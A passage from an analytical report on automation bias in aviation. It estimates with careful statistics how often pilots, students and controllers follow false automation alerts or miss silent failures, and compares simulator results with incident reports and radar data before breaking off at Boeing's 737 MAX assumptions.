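Small groups can also make one condition look worse than another. When Gore and colleagues sorted the pooled simulator events by phase of flight, pilots missed 50 per cent during departure, 47 per cent in cruise, 39 per cent on arrival and 20 per cent while taxiing. The departure figure is based on four misses by eight pilots in one study, and Gore and colleagues advise caution about it. Its interval is 16 to 84 per cent, which includes the rates for all the other phases. A study needs about 96 pilots who each meet the event once to estimate a rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points.

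### Several opportunities per person

Researchers often give each participant several false alerts or silent failures. The binomial interval assumes that observations are independent, but responses by the same person usually are not, because a participant who followed the first false directive is more likely than average to follow the next one. Treating these responses as independent makes the interval too narrow.

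The false directives in the first W/PANES experiment show how to correct for this. Skitka published the percentage of students who followed each number of false directives, from none to all six. Converted to numbers of people, these percentages give 153 errors by 39 students in 234 opportunities, which is an error rate of 0.654 and a mean of 3.92 errors per student.

If every response had been independent, the number of errors per student would have had a variance of

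6 × 0.654 × 0.346 ≈ 1.36.

The actual variance was about 2.9, so the students differed much more than they would by chance. Nine of the 39 students followed all six false directives, and ten followed two or fewer. If responses had been independent, about three students would have followed all six, and four or five would have followed two or fewer.

The ratio of the two variances, 2.9/1.36 or about 2.1, is called the *design effect*. It depends on the number of opportunities per person, *m*, and on the correlation between two responses by the same person, *ρ* (the Greek letter rho):

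design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With six opportunities and a design effect of 2.13, *ρ* is 1.13/5, or about 0.23. At that value, a student who had followed one false directive would follow another 73 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a student who had resisted one.

Dividing the 234 observations by the design effect gives an *effective sample size* of about 110, so the W/PANES data are about as informative as one false directive shown to each of 110 students. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary between repetitions of the experiment, rises from about 0.031 to 0.045. The 95 per cent interval widens from about 59–71 per cent to 56–74 per cent.

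The correlation seems to be higher for omission errors. Skitka gives a variance of 2.28 for the number of missed events, averaged over the students with and without the aid. The students without it missed only about seven events between them, so their variance must have been small, and that of the aided students must have been between about 3.7 and 4.5. Independent misses would have produced a variance of about 1.45, so the design effect is between 2.5 and 3.1, and *ρ* is between 0.3 and 0.4. The second W/PANES experiment gives similar results. The standard deviation of its omission errors was 1.81, which implies a design effect of about 2.6 and a *ρ* of 0.31. One plausible reason for the higher correlation is that a person who stops looking at the gauges becomes likely to miss every event the aid fails to announce, whereas each false directive at least attracts attention.

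Giving the same people more opportunities to err soon adds little precision. With a correlation of 0.23, the effective sample size for the 39 students could not have risen above 39/0.23, or about 170, however many false directives they had met. In Strickland's 2021 experiment on conflict advice, 24 people each received wrong advice 120 times. If the correlation was 0.23 there too, the 2,880 judgements were equivalent to only about 101 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 110 or so from W/PANES. The interval around the 27 per cent error rate would then be 19 to 37 per cent, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 25 to 29. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 21 to 33.

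Some published comparisons do not correct for this correlation, though the correction does not always change the conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, with a chi-squared statistic of 13.54, calculated by counting every trial as a separate observation. If the trials were spread evenly, each participant supplied just over two. A correlation of 0.23 between a person's responses would reduce the statistic to about 10.5, and complete dependence would reduce it to about 6. Both values are above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the difference between cadets and the public remains significant even with the most severe correction.

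### The estimates

In the table, an asterisk marks counts inferred from published percentages, averages or sample sizes. Where people had several opportunities each, the interval comes from dividing both the errors and the opportunities by the design effect and then applying the exact method. A dagger (†) marks intervals calculated with the correlation of 0.23 from W/PANES because the study's own variance is not available. For example, the airline pilots in 1998 faced three silent errors each, so their estimated design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.23 = 1.46.

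| Study and operators | Event | Error type | Errors / opportunities | Rate | 95% interval | Unaided rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992: airline crews | Brief fire warning after a bird strike, automatic checklist | Commission | 3/4 | 75% | 19–99% | Not measured (paper checklist: 1/4) |
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998: airline pilots | False engine fire message | Commission | 24/24* | 100% | 86–100% | Not measured |
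| Mosier and colleagues, 1998: airline pilots | Unannounced automation errors | Omission | 40/72* | About 55% | 41–70%† | Not measured |
| Layton and colleagues, 1994: airline pilots | Poor route suggested automatically | Commission | 4/10 | 40% | 12–74% | 1/10 (10%) |
| Gore and colleagues, 2010: pilots in pooled studies | First unexpected event on the instrument panel | Miss, not always an omission error | 14/34 | 41% | 25–59% | Not measured |
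| Gore and colleagues, 2010: pilots in pooled studies | Wrong clearance sent as text only | Resembles commission | 260/378 | 69% | 64–73%, too narrow | Not measured (voice only: 6/18) |
| Skitka, 1999: students | Unannounced events in W/PANES | Omission | 95/234* | 41% | 29–53% | 7/240* (3%) |
| Skitka, 1999: students | False directives in W/PANES | Commission | 153/234* | 65% | 56–74% | Under 18%, estimated |
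| Skitka, 2000: students alone or in pairs | Unannounced events in W/PANES | Omission | 178/576* | 31% | 25–37% | Not measured |
| Skitka, 2000: students alone or in pairs, usual training | False directives in W/PANES | Commission | 123/192* | 64% | 54–73% | Not measured |
| Dixon and colleagues, 2006: students | False alarms about a gauge | Commission | 90/256* | 35% | 19–54%† | 6–7%, estimated |
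| Dixon and colleagues, 2006: students | Gauge failures, with an alert that missed four in five | Omission | 11/224* | 5% | Under 1–21%† | 6–7%, estimated |
| Strickland and colleagues, 2021: students and members of the public | Wrong advice about an aircraft conflict | Commission | 778/2,880* | 27% | 19–37%† | 11% |
| Bowden and colleagues, 2025: students | First conflict that a highlighter failed to mark | Omission | At least 24/48* | At least 50% | Lower limit 35% | Not measured |

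The inferred W/PANES counts are fairly reliable. The published mean of 2.44 omission errors matches 95 errors by 39 students, and no whole number of errors by 40 students would give it. In the second experiment, each pair of students counts as one unit, which leaves 96 units, or 32 for each kind of training. The three published means correspond to 123, 106 and 83 commission errors, which add up to 312, exactly 96 times the overall mean of 3.25.

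The counts for the 1998 airline pilots are rougher because the number of pilots is approximate. A change of one or two pilots would barely alter the interval for the fire message. For the silent errors, the borrowed correlation is a larger source of uncertainty, but even a *ρ* of 0.4 would widen the interval by only one or two percentage points at each end. The two intervals for Dixon's students are less reliable, because each is based on seven or eight people and the correction assumes that they varied as much as the W/PANES students did.

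Gore and colleagues counted every clearance error separately but did not give the number of pilots. The interval of 64 to 73 per cent therefore cannot be corrected for repeated measurements of the same pilot, and its width is a minimum. The first panel events do not have this problem because each pilot contributes only one. Both pooled rows combine different cockpits and events, but each interval is calculated as if they all had the same underlying rate. The pooled counts already include the 1998 experiment, so adding it again would count it twice.

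Among the studies of professionals in the table, only Layton's route experiment supports an estimate of the excess error rate (last column). That estimate is 30 percentage points, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 60.

### Results that do not belong in the table

Some of the best-known percentages do not measure operator error. For example, pilots given wrong icing advice stalled on 88.89 per cent of approaches, but a stall is a flight outcome that depends partly on how the aircraft responds. Multiplying this rate by the chance that a pilot's error leads to an accident would count part of that response twice.

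Average accuracy does not show how often people followed a wrong aid if they could also make other errors, as they could in the 2007 experiment on choosing artillery targets and its 2012 repetition. Strickland's accuracy figures are usable because there were only two possible answers, so a person who answered wrongly when the aid was wrong had given the same answer as the aid.

The table also leaves out the 42 and 58 per cent miss rates for busy student drone pilots, because those rates include failures that the alert announced. It leaves out the 9.0 per cent for the public and the 3.9 per cent for the West Point cadets because their denominators include trials on which the AI was right. That experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants always received the advice before they could correct their answer.

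Skitka reports that 51 per cent of participants in the second W/PANES experiment made at least one omission error, but this percentage is unusable because it conflicts with other figures in the same report. Fewer than 30 per cent made three or more, and no distribution of errors fits both percentages and the reported mean of 1.85 and standard deviation of 1.81.

The table has no row for licensed air traffic controllers because the abstract of Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment gives no count, and the novices' rates cannot be used for licensed controllers.

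Computer models of the operator might supply missing rates, but validating them requires the same scarce error counts. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues reviewed such models and found 17 separate efforts to model pilot error. Nine had data that allowed a partial check, and none had been fully validated quantitatively, for example by correlating predicted and observed error rates. Wickens and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of errors, because differences between low error rates are hard to measure reliably.

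### Using a rate in a safety calculation

The table supports a range of error probabilities for each kind of event. For an airline pilot flying alone who sees a false engine fire message, the chance of a shutdown is between 79 and 100 per cent, allowing for the doubt about "virtually all". For a poor route suggested automatically, the range is 12 to 74 per cent. For a silent fault visible on the instrument panel, the two relevant rows together cover 25 to 70 per cent. Pilots fail to catch a wrong clearance sent as text between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, though the true range is somewhat wider. These ranges allow only for chance variation among the people tested.

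Each of these probabilities is conditional on the automation having already failed in that particular way. The analyst has to multiply the probability by the frequency of that failure, which must come from engineering data. The failure in the study also has to match the one being analyzed. For example, the rate for false fire messages doesn't apply to a fire that the system fails to report.

Whether to use the full error rate or only its excess over the unaided rate depends on the question. Estimating how many accidents a silent failure will cause requires the full rate, because an accident is just as harmful if the pilot would have missed the fault without the automation. Someone deciding whether to install the automation also needs the unaided rate, and has to count the occasions when the automation works.

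Squaring a single pilot's error rate to estimate the rate for a two-pilot crew assumes that the pilots err independently, which no experiment in the table supports. Until someone measures crews and solo pilots on the same events, the cautious choice is to assume in the main calculation that the second pilot doesn't lower the error rate, and to show separately how much the result would improve if the second pilot did.

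Calculating with both ends of the interval is safer than using only the middle. If pilots receive 1,000 poor automatic route suggestions a year, the estimate is that they will fly 400 of them, but the data are compatible with anything from about 120 to 740. A design that is acceptable at 400 but not at 740 needs a larger experiment before anyone can approve it.

The analyst must also decide whether to use a first-failure rate or a rate from repeated failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a runway alert stays silent ten times a year when an aircraft is in the way of a landing crew, and that one in every 100 aircraft the crews miss leads to a collision. For the chance of missing the aircraft, the pooled studies offer two rates for events outside the window: 80 of 161 for the first such event a pilot met, and 92 of 406 for later ones. The expected number of collisions is

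10 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.050 a year with the first-event rate, and

10 × 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.023 a year with the later-event rate.

That is one collision in 20 years or one in about 43. If the regulator's limit is one in 30 years, the alert fails with the first-event rate and passes with the later-event rate. Ten silent failures a year, spread over many thousands of pilots, would nearly always be the first that a pilot had met, so the first-event rate is the right one and the alert should fail. Its interval of 42 to 58 per cent gives one collision in 17 to 24 years, so the verdict does not depend on sampling error. (The pilots in the pool were mostly not relying on an alert, and many of those who met a first event were looking down at a highway-in-the-sky display, so the two rates serve only to illustrate the method.)

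The substitution makes no difference for the instrument panel, where pilots in the pool missed 41 per cent of both first and later events. For equipment that gives the same pilot a false alert every week, the rate from repeated failures would be the better choice, because that pilot already knows the equipment can be wrong.

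## How well do the estimates agree, and what explains the spread?

The estimated error rates range from 5 per cent, for students whose alert missed most gauge failures, to 100 per cent, for airline pilots who saw a false engine fire message. Small samples would produce some of this spread even if everyone were equally likely to err. Any further spread must come from differences between the events, the equipment, the people or the ways of counting errors.

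### The same event: an engine fire warning

Repeating the same event is the fairest test of consistency, and the NASA experiments used an engine fire warning three times. The two best-known results seem to agree. Three of the four crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine in 1992, and so did all of the roughly 24 pilots in 1998. Even if both groups were equally likely to shut one down, the single exception among these roughly 28 crews and pilots would be one of the four crews about one time in seven.

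But all twelve crews in 1992 saw the fire warning, whichever checklist they had, and only six shut down an engine. The gap between six out of 12 and the 24 out of 24 in 1998 is too large to attribute to small samples. If the underlying rates were equal, all six crews that left both engines running would come from the 1992 experiment only about once in 2,100 times. Even if one of the 1998 pilots left the engine running, as Aviation Today's wording allows, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 360 times.

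The two experiments disagree, probably because the events they simulated differed. In the 1992 experiment, the warning went out after nine seconds, birds had damaged both engines, and shutting one down left the crew with very little thrust. Pilots in the 1998 experiment flew alone with healthy engines. The third experiment, in 2001, showed that two-person crews also follow the false message, which supports the direction of the 1998 result but not its size.

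### The same kind of error on different events

Results agree better when the same laboratory repeats the same task. Students with the usual training followed 65 per cent of false directives in the first W/PANES experiment and 64 per cent in the second. They missed 41 per cent of the failures that the automation did not announce in the first experiment and 31 per cent in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

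Even the same task can give very different rates. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Each study had at least a dozen participants, so chance would rarely produce so wide a gap.

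The rate at which people follow wrong automation varies between events by more than sample size can explain, even among airline pilots. All of the pilots in the 1998 study followed the false fire message, but only four of ten accepted the poor route in the 1994 flight-planning experiment. If the underlying rates were equal, all six pilots who resisted would be in the route experiment by chance about once in 6,400 times. Among novices, the rates were 65 per cent for false directives in W/PANES and 27 per cent for wrong advice about aircraft conflicts, and the intervals for these estimates do not overlap.

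### Pilots, drone operators and controllers

This report has no counts of these errors among working drone crews or licensed controllers, so the three professions cannot be properly compared. On tasks that resemble the work, novices accepted about a third of wrong plans when choosing between uncrewed vehicles and 27 per cent of wrong advice about aircraft conflicts. That difference of about seven points could easily be chance.

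That similarity may reflect the tasks more than the professions. Both tasks offered two options, gave feedback and used an aid that was right about nine times in ten. The evidence for licensed controllers agrees with the student results only in direction. Controllers were worse at detecting a conflict when the probe failed than when they had no probe.

### How much would the next study differ?

Four results for omission errors are similar enough to compare directly. In each, people had several chances to notice a failure on the instruments, and the count includes only failures that the automation did not announce.

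| Participants and task | Silent failures missed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, cockpit simulator, 1998 | 55% | 7 points |
| Students, W/PANES, 1999 | 41% | 5 points |
| Students, W/PANES, 2000 | 31% | 3 points |
| Students, one gauge, 2006 | 5% | 4 points |

The four rates average 33 per cent, with a variance of about 445 squared percentage points. Chance differences between samples account for roughly 25 of that, the average of the squared standard errors. The remaining 420 is an estimate of the *between-study variance*, which is how much the true rates differ from one study to the next. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so the four rates would probably still be far apart even if each study had tested thousands of people.

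A *prediction interval* gives a range for the true rate in a new study of the same kind. It is wider than a confidence interval for the average because a new study may differ from the average, as the existing ones do. For these four results, a 95 per cent prediction interval runs from under 1 to about 98 per cent. (The calculation uses log-odds, which keep the limits between 0 and 100.) Without the 2006 experiment, whose alert was silent for four out of five failures, the interval is still about 6 to 89 per cent. The intervals are wide partly because three or four results give only a poor idea of how much studies vary.

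Pooling the four studies gives 324 misses in 1,106 opportunities, or 29 per cent, with a simple binomial interval of 27 to 32 per cent. That interval is misleadingly narrow, because three of the four studies have rates outside it. The second W/PANES experiment supplies more than half of the opportunities, so the pooled rate mostly describes students on one simplified task and is a poor guide to how often pilots would miss a cockpit fault.

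The pooled simulator studies have a similar weakness. Hooey and colleagues describe their estimates as robust and stable, but warn that the studies differed in events, scenarios and measurement. Pooling them can obscure a real effect, or create a false one if, for example, the studies that tested a certain display also used harder events.

Several other results are not directly comparable with these four. The miss rate with the conflict highlighter is for a single first failure. The rates for busy student drone pilots and for the pooled pilot events cover more than silent failures on the instruments. Stalls, response times and *d′* scores are not miss rates.

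### Whether people expect the automation to fail

The best-supported explanation for the spread, judging by comparisons within single studies, is how much people expect a failure. These comparisons keep the task and scoring the same, so they are better evidence of a cause than differences between studies, where many things change at once.

In the pooled studies, pilots missed the first unexpected event outside the window about twice as often as later ones, but order made no difference for events on the instrument panel. In the life-support studies, participants who had never experienced a failure during practice were more likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it. In Manzey's second experiment, which tracked people's use of the aid over time, failures affected that use more than seeing the aid work properly did.

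The pattern of failures may matter as well as their number. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Automation that works well for long periods gives users little practice in catching its mistakes.

Frequent failures could also explain why students missed only 5 per cent of silent failures in the 2006 study but 41 per cent in the 1999 study, although the two studies may differ in other ways. The second W/PANES experiment put the same twelve automation errors into four trials instead of eight, which should have made students more watchful. They missed fewer silent failures, but the drop was small and could have been due to chance.

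### Competing work and short deadlines

Strong evidence supports high workload as an explanation for omission errors. Student drone pilots caught every system failure while they were only steering, but those with unreliable alerts missed about half while inspecting a target, even though they had the same alerts in both situations. In the simplified control-room task, students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed when their workload was above their own average.

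The effect of short deadlines is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely on it less. The aviation studies do not show a clear pattern either. Novices accepted wrong advice about equally often when they had 60 seconds to choose between two vehicles and when they had eight seconds to judge two aircraft. The airline pilots who accepted a poor route had time to compare alternatives.

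Automation bias can occur even without competing work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research that found it in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on medical images. More time or fewer duties may reduce errors in some jobs, but people won't necessarily use the extra time to check.

### The cost of ignoring a true warning

People have more reason to obey a doubtful warning if ignoring a true one could be disastrous. The best direct evidence comes from two written scenarios in which Skitka varied the risk while the computer and the gauges disagreed.

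In one study, 69 students imagined driving home late at night when the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. The computer gave the warning for half of the students, and the gauges gave it for the rest. Students leaned towards stopping the car when the neighbourhood was safe, whichever source gave the warning, but had no clear preference when stopping meant getting stuck in a dangerous area.

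The nuclear reactor scenario reversed the risk. Shutting down always cut off electricity to thousands of people, but keeping the overheating reactor running released harmful radioactivity only in some versions. Students preferred a shutdown with or without this danger to health, but much more strongly with it. In the scenario with two damaged engines, the distance to the nearest airport determined how dangerous a mistake would be but did not affect which source students believed.

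These results suggest that the stakes have more effect on whether people act than on which source they trust. The stakes could explain why every pilot responded to a false fire message while most rejected a poor route, because ignoring a real fire is far more dangerous than refusing a good route. This explanation relies on comparing separate studies, since no experiment in the group gave the same pilots false warnings with different stakes. Students who choose on paper also face no danger themselves.

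### How visible the contradicting evidence is

Skitka's three written scenarios put the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), students averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the W/PANES simulator, where students had to look at the gauges while doing other tasks, they followed most false directives. This contrast is only indirect evidence, because the written scenarios differ from the simulator in many other ways.

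In the life-support task, participants had to click on an instrument to see its reading for ten seconds, which showed what they had checked. Confirming a diagnosis usually took two to four readings. Most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of those who made all the necessary checks followed it. This comparison is within studies, but participants chose how much to check, and careful people may both open more readings and interpret them better.

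Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a cue without checking the evidence against it, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. Manzey and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which a person looks at the contradicting information without taking it in. A more visible gauge should help most with weak bias. It would help less when a pilot looks straight at a normal engine reading and still believes there is a fire. Visibility therefore probably explains part of the spread, but its share is less certain than that of expectation or workload.

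### Three explanations with weaker support

The evidence on aids that command rather than inform conflicts, even within studies. In a 2001 study, wrong icing advice did more harm when given as a command, but a later experiment did not reproduce the difference. In the 2007 artillery experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific decision. In an earlier life-support study, by contrast, people checked a diagnosis for longer when the aid would act on it unless they vetoed it. They may have checked for longer because the aid set aside a fixed time for the veto.

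Manzey and colleagues directly compared three aids. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried them out once the participant agreed. Automation bias appeared with all three, regardless of how much the aid did. But the experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups, including one without an aid. With about 14 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of around 50 percentage points in the share who followed a wrong diagnosis, so aids that only inform may still have a moderate advantage.

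The evidence that a second person reduces errors is even weaker. In the only experiment that compared them directly, pairs of students made as many errors as students alone. The rate of engine shutdowns was 100 per cent among the 1998 solo pilots and 50 per cent among the 1992 crews, but the second pilot may not explain the difference, because the engines, the warning and the checklists differed too.

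Professional status also explains little of the spread on present evidence. Airline pilots missed 55 per cent of silent failures, and the first group of W/PANES students missed 41 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. The tasks also differed, so even a larger gap would not have shown that professionals are more prone to these errors. Experience does not have a consistent effect either, since it protected radiologists but not the airline pilots in the 1998 study.

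In a broader comparison, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many of the online workers had no incentive to review the advice. This is plausible, but counting studies by whether they found an effect can exaggerate the difference, because experts are hard to recruit and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

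### Chosen scenarios and striking results

Experimenters choose failures that they expect to mislead some people, such as the poor route in the 1994 experiment. If the software had proposed flying straight through a thunderstorm, probably every pilot would have rejected it, and the experiment would have revealed little. This is a sensible way to study how errors happen, but because the chosen failures are hard to catch, the rates probably overstate how often a random sample of all automation failures would mislead people.

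Selection can continue after the experiment if journals prefer statistically significant results. Suppose a wrong recommendation raises the true error rate by 20 percentage points, and researchers test ten pilots with the aid and ten without. By the usual exact test, the difference is significant only if the groups differ by at least five errors, or 50 percentage points. If only significant results were published, every published estimate would be at least two and a half times the true effect.

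It is unclear whether publication bias has shaped the aviation results, because there are too few comparable studies to test for missing ones, for example by checking whether the smallest experiments report the largest effects. Some null results have been published. The route experiment was published although its difference, four pilots against one, was not significant, and Skitka reported that prompts and second crew members made no difference.

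Selective citation is easier to see. In their 2026 article, Jovchevski and colleagues write that 75 per cent of pilots followed a faulty checklist in the 1992 experiment, compared with 25 per cent with a traditional one. They do not mention that each group had only four crews, so a reader could easily mistake the result for a well-established rate. Repeated citation can make such a percentage seem more reliable even though nobody has tested more crews.

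### What the published reviews conclude

Reviews mostly agree that automation bias exists. The blog Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a systematic review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction, and describes the effect as robust. The aviation results support this, because in experiments with a suitable comparison, people usually did worse with a wrong or silent aid than with no aid.

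The estimates agree much less about the size of the effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis of clinical studies in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26 per cent. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, it would turn 20 errors in 100 decisions into about 25. The increases in the aviation-related tasks were far larger. Novices judging aircraft conflicts made about two and a half times as many errors with wrong advice as without it, and W/PANES students missed more than thirteen times as many silent events with the aid as without. The W/PANES ratio is so large partly because unaided students missed almost nothing, so even a modest number of extra misses multiplied the total. A single multiplier would therefore summarise these results no more reliably than a single average rate.

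Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the outcome. This view fits the spread of these estimates more closely. The cockpit evidence best supports variation with the task. The evidence for accountability is weak, because Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made some of the pilots in the 1998 study accountable.

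Jovchevski and colleagues criticise the literature for neglecting the opposite error, rejecting automation that is right. Of the studies they reviewed that blame automation bias on excessive trust, they found only one that mentions how often people do this. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice would miss this kind of error.

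## Do simulator error rates hold in real operations?

Nearly all the available error rates come from simulators and laboratory tasks. Checking them directly would mean comparing how crews respond to the same failure in a simulator and in service, which is hard because the failures are so rare. If a false fire message appears on one flight in 100,000, an airline with 200,000 flights a year will see about two a year. It would need twelve years to collect as many cases as the 1998 NASA experiment.

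### Why simulators may exaggerate errors

Pilots may take less care in a simulator because their lives are not at risk. Gore and colleagues similarly warned that people in experiments accept odd clearances they might question on a real flight. In NASA's 2001 experiment, the importance of an event helped predict how well crews handled it, which suggests that pilots take more care when more is at stake. But real danger could increase some errors, because a frightened pilot might shut down an engine even faster.

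Unfamiliar equipment is another possible cause. The 1992 crews had one day of training on their electronic checklists, while an airline pilot uses the same checklist for years. But inexperience with the equipment cannot explain the errors in the Boeing 747-400 experiment, where pilots who flew that aircraft for a living failed to verify modes they had selected themselves.

Many of the experiments also tested pilots alone, whereas a real flight has a second pilot and a controller who can see the aircraft's altitude and track. NASA's 2001 crews made the same kinds of error as the solo pilots, and pairs of students in W/PANES made as many errors as students working alone. The student result suggests that a second person may help little, but the NASA experiments did not compare airline crews with solo pilots on the same events. A controller who notices that an aircraft has missed its altitude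 makes an accident less likely but does not reduce the pilots' error rate.

### Why simulators may understate errors

Volunteers in a simulator know that researchers are watching and that something will probably go wrong. Before the 1998 flights, the experimenters also reminded pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Pilots on an ordinary flight get no such reminder, so the test should have been easier than a real flight, yet virtually all the pilots tested shut down the engine.

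Failures also happen much more often in experiments than in real operations. If people watch automation more closely after it has failed, frequent failures in an experiment will make them seem more alert than they are at work. The pooled simulator studies support this for events outside the window, but not for events on the instrument panel.

These influences work in opposite directions, and no experiment has measured them all on one task. There is no reason to assume that they cancel out, or that the same correction factor would suit both false warnings and silent failures.

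### What 200 incident reports can show

Pilots and others can report incidents confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues drew about 800 of these reports for *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* and analysed the first 200 that fitted their definition of a monitoring error by an airline crew. The reports dated from February 1992 to February 1996.

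In 64 of the 200, the crew had failed to monitor the automation adequately. Some had tried to follow an airway with the autopilot in a mode that only held a heading. One crew was cleared to cross a point at 24,000 feet, set that altitude and engaged the automatic navigation modes. The aircraft did not descend, and the pilot admitted failing to monitor it. This closely resembles the failure in the 1998 experiment, when the automation did not load an altitude clearance, and here there were two pilots in the cockpit.

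The 64 reports make up 32 per cent of the reported monitoring errors, which is not an error rate. Every report described some adverse consequence, such as a departure from the assigned altitude. Crews had little to report if they corrected a wrong mode within two seconds, and they could not report one they never noticed. The 64 reports could therefore have come from 100 automation errors or from 100,000. Sumwalt and colleagues warn that nobody can infer from their numbers how common monitoring errors are.

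The reports are more useful for showing how errors are detected. Of the 187 that gave this information, the crew detected the error in 100, air traffic control in 84 and an onboard alert in 23 (sometimes more than one caught it at once). The researchers had expected the alerts to catch most of the errors. By the time someone noticed, the aircraft had strayed from its assigned altitude by an average of 1,100 feet, in airspace where controllers normally kept aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically.

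The reports are also some evidence against the explanation that crews miss things because they are busy. In 40 per cent of them, the crew mentioned doing at most one other flight task at the time, although a pilot writing a short account may leave tasks out.

### Counting responses to real conflict alerts

Radar recordings avoid part of this problem because they capture alerts whether or not anything went wrong. The alerts here are conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close and give less notice than a conflict probe does.

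Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts from US control centres that handle high-altitude and cruising traffic. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent. The researchers were looking for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts lead people to ignore true ones or respond late. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. (An earlier version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covered 497 alerts at five centres and put the false share at 47 per cent.)

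This differs sharply from the Illinois drone simulation, where busy student pilots missed more than half of the system failures when their alert was prone to false alarms. The likely reason is that controllers already have the traffic in view and may notice a conflict before the alert goes off. The field data tentatively support this explanation, because controllers relied more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise. An effect that is large in a simulation can evidently disappear in real work where people can see the problem better.

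Two years earlier, the FAA had published a broader analysis, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), which compared radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts at five high-altitude centres and 17 facilities near airports. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the alerts at the centres or 44 per cent of those near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as letting two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. When controllers did respond, they acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time.

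Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were unnecessary or a nuisance, meaning that they told the controller nothing useful. The other figures in the study seem to explain this range. At the centres, controllers responded to 38 per cent of alerts, and about a third of those responses came after the alert:

0.38 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13,

which leaves 87 per cent. The same calculation for the facilities near airports leaves about 81 or 82 per cent. If that is how the researchers reached their estimate, an alert that a controller wrongly ignored would count as a nuisance. The estimate therefore can't show how often controllers wrongly ignore alerts, though the absence of operational errors suggests that they rarely did so with serious results.

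Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, partly because so many of them might make controllers less sensitive to genuine ones. But Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to how the software decides when to sound an alert. Wickens and colleagues have more direct evidence on the cry-wolf effect, but the two studies may not be independent, because both used data from five high-altitude centres and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis.

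Neither study gives a commission error rate, although the 2009 data come close. About 223 of the 495 alerts (45 per cent) were false, and each was a chance to act on a wrong warning. If the responses were independent, that would be enough to measure an error rate to within about seven percentage points, much more precisely than most cockpit experiments. But a change of course around the time of a false alert is not necessarily an error. The controller may have decided on it before the alert, or may have wanted extra distance between the aircraft.

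Omission errors are even harder to measure, because a sample of alerts excludes every conflict that the system failed to announce. Researchers would have to search radar recordings for aircraft that came too close, or nearly did, without an alert.

The share of alerts that are true also varies too much to assume that one country's results apply elsewhere. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* includes West African data in which only two of 315 alerts were true, too few to measure how controllers respond to true alerts.

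### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

Before an aircraft enters service, manufacturers need to know how pilots will respond to failures, but no field data exist yet. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing dealt with this problem for the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. The findings were preliminary because Indonesia and Ethiopia were still investigating the crashes.

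The 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer from its electric motor.

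Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, and told the NTSB that it had made these assumptions, among others:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
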